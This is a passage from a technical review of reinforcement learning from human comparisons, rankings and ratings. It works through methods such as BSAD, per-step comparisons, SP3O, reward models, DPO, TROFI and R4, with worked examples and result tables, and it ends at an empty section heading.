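The impossibility proof mentioned earlier, for judges who rank current values instead of past averages, uses only two actions. Action b is always worth 0, and the value of action a changes at random from round to round, in one of two ways. The judge has a temperature of 0.1.

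| | Value of a in each round | Average value of a | How often the judge prefers a |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | −0.5 (31% of rounds) or 0.15 (69%) | −0.05 | 57% |
| World 2 | −0.02 (58% of rounds) or 0.10 (42%) | +0.03 | 57% |

World 1 is a milder form of Yu's example, with frequent small gains and occasional large losses. The rankings are the same in both worlds, so the learner behaves the same in both. If it picks *a* in a fraction *x* of the rounds, it loses on average 0.05*x* per round in World 1 and 0.03(1 − *x*) in World 2. The safest choice is *x* = 37.5%, which loses about 0.019 per round in either world, and more experience doesn't reduce this loss.

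Knowing the link function doesn't help here. Inverting it at a win rate of 57% gives a value of 0.027 for a, which is nearly right in World 2 and has the wrong sign in World 1. The link function is curved, so the average of the win rates is not the win rate at the average value. ZPG avoids this error by asking many judges about the same two episodes and converting their answers into a gap before it averages over pairs. This isn't possible in Liu's setting, because the values change before the learner can ask again.

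Learning becomes possible again if the values change slowly enough. The learner pools the most recent rankings, estimates the current values by inverting the link function, and passes the estimates to a standard algorithm for numeric feedback. Pooling more rankings averages out more of the judge's mistakes, but the oldest rankings reflect values that have since changed.

If the judge ranks all the actions by their average value over all past rounds, the values may change at any speed. With values between −1 and 1, the average after t rounds moves by at most 2/t, so it becomes stable. This result requires the judge to make mistakes at a steady rate, i.e., the temperature must not shrink as the number of rounds grows. If the judge ranks only actions that the learner has tried, the proof again requires the values to change slowly, with a total change that grows more slowly than the cube root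 of the number of rounds. In simulations, the method also worked when the values changed faster than that.

With an almost error-free judge, even rankings of average rewards can fail to show the learner which option is now better. Suppose *a* gives a reward of 0.1 and *b* gives 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then *a* gives 0 and *b* gives 0.2 for another 1,000. In the last 2,000 rounds, either *b* gives 1 and *a* gives 0, or *a* gives 0.4 and *b* gives 0.2. To do well in the first case, the learner must rarely try *a* in those rounds. In the second case, so few tries don't raise *a*'s average above *b*'s, so the ranking stays the same and the learner never discovers that *a* now gives twice the reward of *b*. A noisier judge would reveal the change, because *b* would rank first less often as *a*'s average rose.

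### A group of failures still has a winner

Episodes with returns of −91, −92, −98 and −99 have the same order and the same gaps as episodes with returns of 9, 8, 2 and 1. Even if a learner recovers every gap exactly, it can determine the returns only up to an added constant, which is not enough to establish whether any of the episodes is acceptable.

Leaving out the absolute level of the returns does little harm to the policy update, because a constant added to every return acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. Making the best of four crashes more likely also helps early in training, when a gentler crash is progress. But if all the failures are equally bad, they tie and every weight is zero. Yu mentions this as a limit on harder tasks in which the agent must reach a goal. The missing level matters most to the people running the training, who cannot tell from rankings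 alone whether the policy is good enough to use.

The simplest remedy is to compare every episode with the same reference. If the reference is barely acceptable, the share of judges who prefer a new episode to it shows whether that episode is acceptable. Wang and colleagues take their reference from a random policy, which fixes a zero point but doesn't set a useful standard. A poor reference also becomes less informative as the policy improves, because judges give almost the same answers for any large gap. One would then have to choose a new reference and measure it against the old one. A reference can be used alongside the ranking within the group. In the ArenaRL tests, comparing runs only with a reference run produced a worse policy than comparing all pairs.

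Ratings supply a standard in words. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model them with cutpoints on the scale of returns. If ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on are the cutpoints and F is the logistic curve, then

P(rating k) = F(ψ_k − R) − F(ψ_(k−1) − R)

For example, suppose "poor" ends at 3 and "good" begins at 7, with "acceptable" in between. An episode with a return of 8 gets "good" 73% of the time and "acceptable" 26% of the time, and one with a return of −91 practically always gets "poor". The learner estimates the cutpoints along with the returns, and they need not be evenly spaced. Adding 100 to all the returns and all the cutpoints would not change any rating, so the absolute level comes from what the judge means by "acceptable" and drifts if the judge's standard does.

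A supervisor can also stop the agent when it does too badly. Baur and colleagues assume that the chance of a stop at any step depends on the accumulated shortfall S, which adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available, and may count older mistakes less:

P(stop now) = 1 − e^(−λS)

The constant λ measures how strict the supervisor is. At λ = 0.1, the chance of a stop is 18% when S is 2 and 63% when S is 10. The formula compares each action with the best alternative, not with another episode, so a supervisor would be likely to stop every episode in a group of bad failures. An episode that runs to the end without a stop is also evidence. A stop doesn't show what the agent should have done instead.

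MAVRL fits a single reward function to comparisons, ratings, stops and demonstrations, using a separate formula for each, so nobody has to choose how to weight them. On the benchmarks, combining types of feedback worked better than using a single type and produced policies that coped better with changes to the environment. But the researchers simulated the feedback, so the results don't show how closely people's ratings and stops follow these formulas.

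## What a ranking leaves out about single actions

A ranking of complete episodes doesn't show which actions decided the order. An episode may contain hundreds of good actions and one disastrous one, but the judge ranks it only as a whole. Working out which actions caused the result is called the credit assignment problem.

### One bad step in a hundred

Suppose a robot carries a cup across a building in 100 steps and passes an obstacle on the left or the right at each step. Passing on the left at step 37 spills the cup, and at the other 99 steps the side doesn't matter. The policy still picks each side half the time, so about half of a large group of episodes contain a spill. The judge ranks these below the others and makes no other distinctions. An episode without a spill beats half of the other episodes and ties with the rest, which gives it a weight of +0.5. An episode with a spill gets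 −0.5.

The learner applies this weight to every action in the episode. After a spill, it makes all 100 choices less likely by the same amount, so the mistake at step 37 counts no more than a harmless turn at step 80.

Over many episodes the errors cancel out. The robot passes on the right at step 80 about as often in episodes with a spill as in episodes without one, so training raises and lowers the probability of that choice equally. Training always lowers the probability of passing on the left at step 37. The table compares the accidental changes at the harmless steps with the correct change at step 37, to show how quickly the errors cancel if each step has its own parameter.

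| Episodes | Accidental change at one harmless step | Accidental changes at all 99 together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the correct change | 9.9 times the correct change |
| 25 | 20% | 2.0 times |
| 99 | 10% | 1.0 times |
| 400 | 5% | 0.5 times |

The learner needs about 99 episodes before the useful part of the update is as large as the part due to chance. If each episode had 1,000 steps, it would need about 1,000 episodes. If the judge pointed to step 37, one episode would be enough.

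This problem comes from getting only one judgment per episode, whether a rank or a score. If the judge had scored each episode 1 or 0 and the learner had subtracted the average score, the weights would again have been +0.5 and −0.5.

### Late feedback and coarse feedback

Yu ran an experiment that separates these two losses. Some learners gave every action in an episode the same weight, based on the whole episode. Others weighted each action only by what happened from that step on. Yu tested both types with true returns and with comparisons. The table gives the average final return over five runs.

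| Task | Whole episode, returns | Whole episode, comparisons | Each step, returns | Each step, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 228 ± 67 | 151 ± 149 | 242 ± 33 | 262 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 1,393 ± 343 | 1,627 ± 552 | 1,287 ± 274 | 1,594 ± 451 |
| Half Cheetah | 2 ± 141 | −39 ± 64 | 1,123 ± 170 | 1,094 ± 179 |

On Half Cheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, learners that weighted whole episodes learned almost nothing, even from exact returns. Replacing returns with comparisons made little difference at either level of detail. On the other two tasks, results varied too much between runs to show a clear effect of either the level of detail or the switch to comparisons.

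Theory suggests that having only a single score per episode need not hurt learning this much. Efroni and colleagues' method works out a reward for each action from many totals, rather than spreading each score over all the actions. If the environment is known, the method's regret grows in proportion to the length of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to the square root of the length. It also proves that when a learner receives a score for each of several equal segments of an episode, the best achievable regret does not depend on the number of segments, apart from logarithmic factors. A likely reason is that the learner only has to find the policy with the highest total, so it loses little by seeing only totals.

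*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives a similar result, again in a known environment, for rewards that change from episode to episode. Its algorithm receives only the total reward for each episode, but its regret matches the best known for policy optimization methods that receive a reward at every step.

These guarantees require the same states and actions, or known features of them, to recur in different combinations. Plain weighting of whole episodes does not estimate rewards for single actions, and Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with episode length if good behaviour is hard to find. For example, if only one sequence of 20 left-or-right choices reaches the goal, a random policy succeeds about once in a million episodes, and all episodes before the first success tie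 in the ranking.

The picture changes when the judge gives only a yes or no. In the model that Du and colleagues use, the chance of a "yes" for a segment is the logistic function of its total reward. If an episode is worth 10, the judge approves it 99.995% of the time, and slightly better or worse episodes get the same mark. Shorter segments have smaller totals, so the marks vary more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend these results to large state spaces. They prove that, whatever the algorithm, regret must grow at least in proportion to

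e^(H·r/2m) · √m

where H is the number of steps, r the largest reward per step and m the number of segments. The table shows this quantity for 100 steps worth up to 0.1 each.

| Segments per episode | Size of the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 148 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 10.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. With very short segments, the marks become nearly random and the bound rises again. Comparisons should be affected less than approval marks as long as the episodes in a group are similar in value, because a comparison depends only on the gap in value between two episodes.

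Chatterji and colleagues study learning from one success-or-failure label per episode, and their learner maximizes the chance of success rather than total reward. The best action can then depend on the whole episode so far. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute should take risks that a leading team should avoid, even with the ball in the same place. Their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but has extra factors for the length of the episode, the number of states and the flatness of the logistic curve, which can be exponentially large. A computationally practical algorithm has a bound that grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3 and requires further assumptions about the environment.

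In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) let the judge give each episode one of several grades. They find that these finer grades leave the rate of growth the same, with a similar exponential factor. Chatterji and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether ranked episodes would allow faster learning than success marks.

### Working backwards from the last step

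One way to find out which action mattered is to change only one action at a time. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do this with an algorithm called BSAD, short for batched sequential action dueling. It starts with the last step of the episode and works backwards:

1. For each state that can occur at the last step, the learner finds the best action through repeated comparisons and fixes it.
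2. It moves to the step before. In each state there, it runs a batch of M episodes with one action and another batch with a rival action. After this action, all the episodes follow the choices that it has already fixed.
3. The judge says which batch has the higher average return, counting only what happens from this state on.
4. The learner repeats this with different rivals, favouring those that may still turn out to be better. It stops when, in every state, one action's win rate is reliably above one half against every other action.
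5. It fixes these actions and moves back another step, until it reaches the start.

The two batches differ only in one action and in luck, so the judge's answer reflects that action. The cancer experiment described earlier compared doses in a similar way, but BSAD does not need to restart from the same state. Before the step under study, it steers towards states it has visited less often, so that it eventually reaches all of them.

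Batches are necessary because comparing single episodes can favour the wrong action. Suppose action *a* returns 10 one time in ten and 0.9 otherwise, and action *b* always returns 1. Action *a* has the higher average return, 1.81, but wins only 10% of single comparisons. Yu's risky action had the opposite problem, as it won often but had the lower average return. The next table shows how often a batch of *a* beats a batch of *b*. The last column gives M divided by the square of the margin above one half, which is the part of BSAD's sample complexity that depends on M.

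| Batch size M | *a* wins | M / margin² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | The wrong action wins |
| 4 | 34% | The wrong action wins |
| 7 | 52% | 14,900 |
| 10 | 65% | 440 |
| 23 | 91% | 140 |
| 50 | 99% | 200 |

In a small test on a task of this type, BSAD learned the wrong policy with batches of two and four, and the right one with larger batches. As the batch size grew, the number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose, as shown in the table.

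With probability at least 1 − δ, BSAD finds the best policy, and up to constants and logarithms the number of episodes is at most

S · A³ · H³ · M · log(1/δ) / (g · p)²

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The smallest margin by which a best action's win rate exceeds one half is g, and p is the chance of reaching the hardest-to-reach state under the policy that is best at reaching it. The bound grows as a power of H rather than exponentially. The corresponding bound for numeric rewards contains A instead of A³, a difference of a factor of 100 with ten actions. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than learning from rewards. In their test, BSAD did about as well as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that receives the rewards, but the test had only two steps and a judge who made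 no mistakes. BSAD must also visit each state many times, so it does not carry over directly to tasks like robot control, where the same state almost never occurs twice.

### Comparing the rest of each episode

Yu's per-step method works with neural networks and large state spaces. Eight episodes start from the same state and then develop separately. At step t, the judge takes each pair of episodes that are still running and says which one did better from that step to the end, or that they tied. The weight of an episode's action at step t is

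(wins − losses from step t on) / (number of other episodes still running)

This is the centred rank again, recalculated at each step for the rest of the episode. In the cup example, all episodes are equal after step 37, so later actions get a weight of zero. The 36 actions before the spill are still penalized for it because it happens after them. The learner therefore needs about 36 episodes to learn what took 99 before.

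Comparing episodes at the same step creates another problem, since by then they are in different situations. A robot that is already near its goal will beat one that is far away, whatever either does next. Yu corrects for this with the critic mentioned earlier, a network V that gives each state a value and learns from the same comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model. The weight becomes the average, over the other running episodes j, of

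result − (2 / (1 + e^−(V(s) − V(s_j))) − 1)

where s is the state of the episode in question and the result is +1, 0 or −1. The part in brackets is the result that the critic expects from the two states alone. If V is higher by 2, the critic expects +0.76. A win then counts for only 0.24, and a loss for −1.76.

The critic must learn only from earlier batches. Its prediction then can't depend on the action being weighted, so it acts as a baseline.

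Yu proves that, on average, this update is the ordinary policy gradient with the return from step t on replaced by the product of two factors. The first is the win rate of that return against episodes of the same policy that are still running at step t. The second is the chance that at least one opponent is still running. If only 10% of episodes last that long, this chance is 52% in a group of eight, so steps that late count about half as much.

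When the environment is deterministic and the policy's later choices are fixed, the update ranks actions by their true values. It therefore shrinks small deviations from the best policy and amplifies small moves towards a better action. The steps may not add up to an improvement in any single objective, because each step has its own win rate.

### What per-step comparison achieves

Yu tested the method on six simulated tasks: the lunar lander, Acrobot, the hopper, Half Cheetah, balancing a pole on a cart, and finding a key to open a door in a small grid. The simulator supplied the comparisons in the main experiments. The table gives average final returns over ten runs for three of the tasks. PPO receives a numeric reward at every step. The last column shows results for the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues.

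| Task | PPO, numeric rewards | Per-step comparisons | With critic | Self-play, whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 235 ± 18 | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 | 102 ± 47 |
| Hopper | 1,761 ± 302 | 1,881 ± 414 | 2,114 ± 171 | 2,564 ± 688 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,488 ± 1,026 | 1,481 ± 162 | 2,196 ± 523 | 1,310 ± 363 |

Per-step comparisons did better than PPO on the lander, about as well on the hopper, and led to success in every run of the grid task. Self-play reached 1,310 on Half Cheetah, even though it gets one verdict per episode, like the whole-episode learners that learned almost nothing there. Yu's version passes the scores to PPO, whose own critic can learn which states tend to occur in winning episodes and so recover part of the missing credit, similar in spirit to the estimates of Efroni and colleagues. The critic did this much less well on the lander.

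On Half Cheetah, PPO still scored about twice as high as the best comparison-based method. Comparisons explain little of this gap, because a learner that was given the true return from each step onward but had no critic reached only 1,622. The more likely cause is noise from the rest of the episode, since an action's weight in Yu's method still depends on up to 1,000 later actions, many of them random. PPO can weight an action largely by its immediate reward and the value of the states that follow soon after.

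Yu also tried to get closer to this by taking the weights directly from a network trained on the comparisons, without using the observed results. This version learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse and ended at 798, because the policy began exploiting the network's mistakes about actions. A reward model trained on the same comparisons reached 2,371, about the same as the version with a critic.

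Comparing all pairs at every step takes many judgements, about 10 million on Half Cheetah over 3 million steps of training. Yu found that a tenth of them is enough if the judge compares all eight episodes at every tenth step and the ten actions in between share a weight. The version without a critic then kept 99% of its final return on Half Cheetah and lost nothing on the lander. With a similar number of comparisons, but with each episode compared to only one other at every step, that version kept only 81% on Half Cheetah.

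With a tenth of the comparisons, the method with a critic kept only 77% of its Half Cheetah return, which was just slightly better than the version without a critic. Even then, it needed 100 rankings for each group of eight episodes instead of one. The episodes must also start from the same state, so the method needs a simulator that can be reset.

### Comparing short segments

Another approach is to cut the episodes into pieces and let the judge compare those. *SP3O*, short for segment pairwise proximal policy optimisation (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), does this without a reward model, a critic or a shared starting state.

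A segment's own reward is not a sufficient basis for judging it. If one robot is moving towards its goal and another away from it, both may be at the same average distance during the segment, but the first is clearly doing better. Assmus and colleagues therefore assume that the judge also considers where a segment ends:

P(judge prefers segment 1) = F(value of segment 1 − value of segment 2)

value of a segment = its reward + γ^(L−1) × expected future return after its last action

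F is the logistic curve, L is the number of steps in the segment, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The judge estimates the future return under the policy that produced the segment, with an error of at most ν. For example, suppose two 20-step segments earn the same reward, but one ends in a position worth 5 and the other in a position worth 2. With γ = 0.99, the judge prefers the segment with the better ending 92% of the time. A judge who looked only at the reward within the segments would choose at random.

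Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes, cut them into segments of L steps and pair the segments at random.
2. Ask for several judgements of each pair and run the logistic curve backwards to estimate the gap in value, as ZPG does.
3. Make the actions in the better segment more likely and those in the worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap.
4. Reuse the same comparisons for several updates, correcting for how far the policy has moved and limiting how much any one comparison can change it.

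The learner still gives all the actions in a segment the same weight, but each segment now has only L actions. Assmus and colleagues prove that the result points in the same direction as the true policy gradient if the judge includes the expected future return and the segments come from the current policy.

The length of the segments involves a trade-off. If the judge watches N steps per round, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

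(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

Longer segments increase the first term, because the judge sees fewer of them in the same viewing time. They reduce the second term, because the judge's forecast matters less. With γ = 0.99, segments of five steps leave 96% of the forecasting error and segments of 50 steps leave 61%, but the first term is 3.2 times as large with 50 steps as with five. In tests on Half Cheetah, the best length grew as the judge watched more steps, as the formula predicts.

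Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with ZPG, DPO with new comparisons, and P3O, an earlier method that learns directly from comparisons of complete outputs. They used three simulated robots (Half Cheetah, a swimmer and a four-legged ant), with 100 runs per setting. As episodes became longer, SP3O's average reward per step rose on the ant and the swimmer and held steady on Half Cheetah, while ZPG's fell on all three. With the longest episodes, SP3O beat the other methods on every robot with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. A designer who had to choose the segment length in advance might do less well.

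The simulated judge also had an advantage over a person, because it valued the end of a segment using the reward that the robot went on to earn in the rest of the episode. Assmus and colleagues matched the methods on the number of steps in the compared pairs, but the verdict on a five-step segment reflected much more than five steps. The matching also gave SP3O far more judgements. With 1,000-step episodes, 20-step segments and 50 judgements per pair, it used about 11 million over training, while the methods that compare complete episodes used 225,000 or fewer.

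The method also worked for training a language model, GPT-J, to write less toxic text. The segments were sentences, and a program that rates toxicity acted as the judge. With texts of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did better than DPO and about as well as P3O. With 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while DPO and P3O became slower. Toxicity suits this approach because a toxic sentence is usually recognisable on its own, whereas a sentence in a mathematical argument may look fine and still not help reach a solution.

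### What the judge has to do

All three methods recover information about single actions by asking the judge for more than one ordering of complete episodes.

| Method | What the judge compares | What this requires beyond ranking episodes |
|---|---|---|
| BSAD | Two batches of episodes, from a given state on | Averaging the returns of many episodes |
| Yu's per-step comparison | The rest of each episode, from many different steps | Many rankings per group, each ignoring what happened earlier |
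| SP3O | Two short segments from different situations | Forecasting what the policy will do next, and several judgements per pair |

None of these experiments used human judges, and people might find some of the tasks unnatural. For example, a person ranking the second halves of several car journeys would have to ignore that one car had scraped a wall in the first half. Forecasting may be easier, since people seem to consider where a segment ends without being asked, but they would have to predict how this policy would continue, not how a competent driver would.

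## How this differs from training a reward model first

Instead of asking the judge more detailed questions, the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a reward at every step that explains the answers the judge has already given. Zhang and Ying divide it into three stages:

1. Train a starting policy.
2. Collect pairs of episodes, ask people which episode in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to their answers.
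3. Train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, on the rewards that the model outputs.

Both routes can start from the same comparisons, which a direct method turns straight into changes in the policy.

### Fitting rewards to comparisons

The reward model takes a state and an action and outputs a number. The sum of its outputs over an episode is the episode's predicted return. Training makes the judge's actual answers as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model by minimising, over all comparisons,

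loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(predicted return of the preferred episode − predicted return of the other)))

If the model predicts returns of 2 for episode A and 1 for episode B, it assigns a 73% probability to the judge preferring A. If the judge does prefer A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the predicted returns a little. If the judge prefers B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the other way, 2.7 times as strongly.

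A reward model can keep learning from old comparisons as long as the judge's standard stays the same, which is one advantage of training it first. A direct method weights each episode by how it did against other episodes from the current policy, so the weights go out of date when the policy changes.

A reward model can also score episodes that no judge has seen, with very little extra work. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) give a practical example from video games in *TROFI*. Games often change daily during production, so developers have to retrain their computer-controlled characters repeatedly, and a reward model trained once can help each time.

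Finally, the reward model can learn to assign credit to single steps. In the cup example, passing the obstacle on the left at step 37 is the only choice that consistently separates the worse episodes from the better ones. Given enough comparisons, the model assigns the low reward to that step, and training no longer penalizes the policy for the other 99.

### What can go wrong

A reward model that sums a reward for each step may have the wrong form, because an episode's value may not be such a sum. Suppose a cleaning robot should visit every room once. A reward for being in the kitchen also encourages the robot to stay there, and no per-step reward can express "once" unless the state records which rooms the robot has visited.

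Several reward functions can fit the same comparisons. If all the compared episodes have 100 steps, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 100 to every predicted return and changes no comparison. But if the agent can later end an episode early, the extra reward encourages it to keep the episode going. Zhang and Ying add that some reward functions that fit the feedback may make it hard for an agent to learn a good policy.

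Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that most methods fit the reward model to comparisons of episodes or segments, then train the policy on the model's output at each step. The comparisons constrain only the sum of these outputs, so the values for single steps can be unreliable. Their method updates the policy using estimates for whole segments, and it did better than existing methods on simulated robots.

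The policy can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Pref-GRPO reports that when an image generator was trained on scores from HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. The same thing happened to the version of Yu's method that relied on a trained network alone. The network's accuracy at comparing states did not reveal the problem, because it stayed at about 67%. A version that corrected the network's estimates with the observed comparisons did not deteriorate, so Yu advises never using a learned model's estimates alone.

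The reward model may also score new behaviour inaccurately, because as the policy improves, its episodes look less and less like those the judge compared. The usual remedy is to keep collecting comparisons and refit the model, which reduces the saving in judgements.

### Three correct comparisons and a wrong reward

A fitted reward can be wrong even if the judge makes no mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove this with a task that has one step and three actions. Action *a* is worth 1, and *b* and *c* are worth 0. Four demonstrators show how they act:

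| Demonstrator | Behaviour | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always *a* | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | *b* 95% of the time, otherwise *a* | 0.05 |
| 4 | Always *c* | 0 |

The judge correctly says that demonstrators 1, 2 and 3 are each better than demonstrator 4. The learner looks for the rewards that make these three comparisons most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. The rewards must be nonnegative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

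| Rewards for *a*, *b*, *c* | Chance that 1 beats 4 | Chance that 2 beats 4 (same for 3) | Probability of all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (true) | 73% | 51% | 0.19 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 62% | 62% | 0.24 |
| 0, 1, 0 (best fit) | 50% | 72% | 0.26 |

The best fit gives the best action a reward of 0, and a policy trained on the fitted rewards always chooses *b*, which is worth nothing. This happens because two of the three comparisons involve demonstrators who mostly choose *b*. Even if the rewards can add up to more than 1, *b* still gets a higher reward than *a*.

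However, the example depends on the judge never comparing demonstrator 1 with demonstrators 2 and 3. With those two comparisons added, the best fit is the true reward. The missing comparisons would also mislead a direct method that weights each demonstrator by wins minus losses, because *b* would get a total weight of 1.9 and *a* only 1.1. A learner that keeps ranking its own episodes would avoid the problem, because it would soon compare *a* with *b*.

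Kim and colleagues propose keeping every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most a stated amount. In the example, this method finds the right action only because the learner is told that demonstrator 1 is optimal, which the three comparisons do not show.

### DPO: a policy that doubles as a reward model

Direct preference optimisation lies between the two routes. It has no separate reward model, but it derives its update by assuming that a reward exists. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation:

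1. Choose an objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the starting one.
2. Solve for the best policy. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer y by e^(r(y)/β) and divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z.
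4. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap between two answers.

The result is a probability that depends only on the two policies:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β·(ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))))

DPO adjusts the policy to make the judge's choices as probable as possible under this formula. Suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. At β = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance that the judge prefers A. At β = 0.1, it gives only 53%. To reach 80%, training would have to change the ratio of A's probability to B's by a factor of about a million instead of four. A small β therefore allows the policy to move much further from the reference.

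*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that its method performed as well as or better than earlier ones, including those based on PPO, with almost no tuning. The paper left open how well the policy generalises to new situations compared with one trained on an explicit reward model, and whether the policy can over-optimise its implied reward.

The derivation needs a known link function, because step 4 uses Bradley-Terry, and an environment without chance. When a language model writes an answer, each new state is the text so far plus the next token, so the policy alone determines how probable the answer is. In other tasks, chance also plays a part. If an agent places the same bet twice and wins once, the judge prefers the winning episode, but both episodes contain the same action, so the formula always gives each an equal chance of being preferred. From such episodes, DPO can learn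 how often the bet beats other actions, but not how much the agent wins or loses.

This probably contributed to DPO's poor result in Zhang and Ying's grid task, where 40% of moves went the wrong way. There were other causes too, because the version of DPO that kept collecting new comparisons did far better under the same randomness. ZPG works in random environments because it does not need a formula for the best policy.

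DPO has an advantage if the reward model has the wrong form. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares the two for simple policies and for reward models that are weighted sums of known features. If the true reward isn't such a sum, training with a reward model leaves a constant extra error, while DPO's error shrinks towards zero if β is chosen suitably.

### The same comparisons, used both ways

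Yu tested both approaches on the same comparisons. The direct approach was the per-step method described earlier, with or without its critic. The other approach fitted a reward for each state and action to the last five batches of comparisons, then used PPO to train a policy on that reward. The table gives the average final return over ten runs.

| Task | Reward model and PPO | Direct | Direct, with critic | Comparisons the reward model got right |
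|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,827 ± 162 | 1,881 ± 414 | 2,114 ± 171 | 100% |
| Half Cheetah | 2,371 ± 690 | 1,481 ± 162 | 2,196 ± 523 | 99% |
| Acrobot | −208 ± 110 | −128 ± 94 | −86 ± 3 | 80% |
| Lunar lander | 205 ± 11 | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 | 70% |

The reward model did worst, relative to the direct methods, on the two tasks where it explained the fewest comparisons. Only the difference on the lander was statistically significant. On the key-and-door grid task, the two approaches learned about equally fast. Yu had predicted that the reward model would do about as well as direct comparisons on the lander and Acrobot.

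The lander's result is probably due to the form of the model, which adds up a predicted reward for each step. Much of the lander's return comes as a single bonus or penalty at the end, which is hard to predict from the state and action just before it. In Half Cheetah, most of the reward is for speed and comes a little at every step, so a sum of rewards fits well.

On Half Cheetah, however, PPO did almost twice as well with the real rewards as with a reward model that got 99% of comparisons right. PPO learns from the rewards for single steps, and a model can get these wrong even if it orders nearly all episodes correctly.

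The test leaves out two of the conditions under which the routes should differ most. The simulated judge made no mistakes, so the reward model could not benefit from averaging them out. Comparisons were also plentiful, so the experiment does not show which route does better with a few hundred.

### TROFI: ranking a few episodes to label many

TROFI addresses the case of few judgements. It learns offline, that is, from a fixed collection of recorded episodes without any new attempts at the task. It works in three steps:

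1. Rank a small share of the recorded episodes.
2. Fit a reward for each state to fragments of these episodes, assuming that a fragment of a better episode is better than a fragment of a worse one.
3. Use this reward to label every state in the collection, and train a policy on the labelled data with a standard offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

Sestini and colleagues tested it on 12 datasets of simulated robots (a hopper, a half cheetah and a walker) and on a 3D game. They report that it outperforms the true reward overall, but their main results use the best of four ranking shares for each dataset. Adding up their scores for the 12 robot datasets at each share gives a different result.

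| Reward used for training | Total score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 992 |
| Learned, all episodes ranked | 960 |
| Learned, 50% ranked | 987 |
| Learned, 10% ranked | 971 |
| Learned, 5% ranked | 963 |
| Learned, best share chosen for each dataset | 1,018 |

At any fixed share of the data, the learned reward did slightly worse than the true one. It needed little ranking, though, which is the more useful finding. For the hopper, 5% of the data was ten episodes, or at most 45 comparisons. The episodes were ranked by true return, not by people.

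On some datasets the learned reward beat the true one even at a fixed share. On one Half Cheetah dataset, the policy scored 55.1 with a reward learned from ranking 5% of the episodes and 48.2 with the true reward. Sestini and colleagues attribute this to the policy's estimates of future returns, which correlated with actual returns at 0.56 under the learned reward and 0.14 under the true one. When they rescaled the true reward to look more like the learned one, the policy improved. The size and spread of a reward can therefore affect learning even when the order of the episodes stays the same.

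### R4: rewards from rated episodes

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) fits a reward model to ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Its method, R4, repeatedly takes one episode from each rating class, predicts the episodes' returns and ranks the predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between each episode's predicted rank and its class. If three episodes belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump as the predicted returns change, so R4 uses a smoothed version that a network can learn from.

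R4 needs no numeric boundaries between classes. An earlier rating method sets such boundaries and pulls all the predicted returns in a class towards the same midpoint. Kharyal and colleagues show that this can rule out the judge's true reward function. With R4, the reward functions that minimise the loss are exactly those that place every episode below all the episodes in higher classes. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes and that the network can represent the true reward. The ratings alone don't determine which of these functions to choose.

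On six simulated robot tasks with simulated ratings, R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks and reached a higher final return on four tasks. One of the other methods learned from ratings and three learned from comparisons.

Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate recorded episodes, with each person giving 100 ratings per task. The participants chose how many classes to use, from 4 to 12, and often rated episodes with similar true returns differently. R4 still beat the earlier rating method on both tasks and did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. The methods it was compared with all fit rewards too, so these results don't show whether R4 would beat a method that learns directly from rankings.

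### How much harder comparisons are in theory

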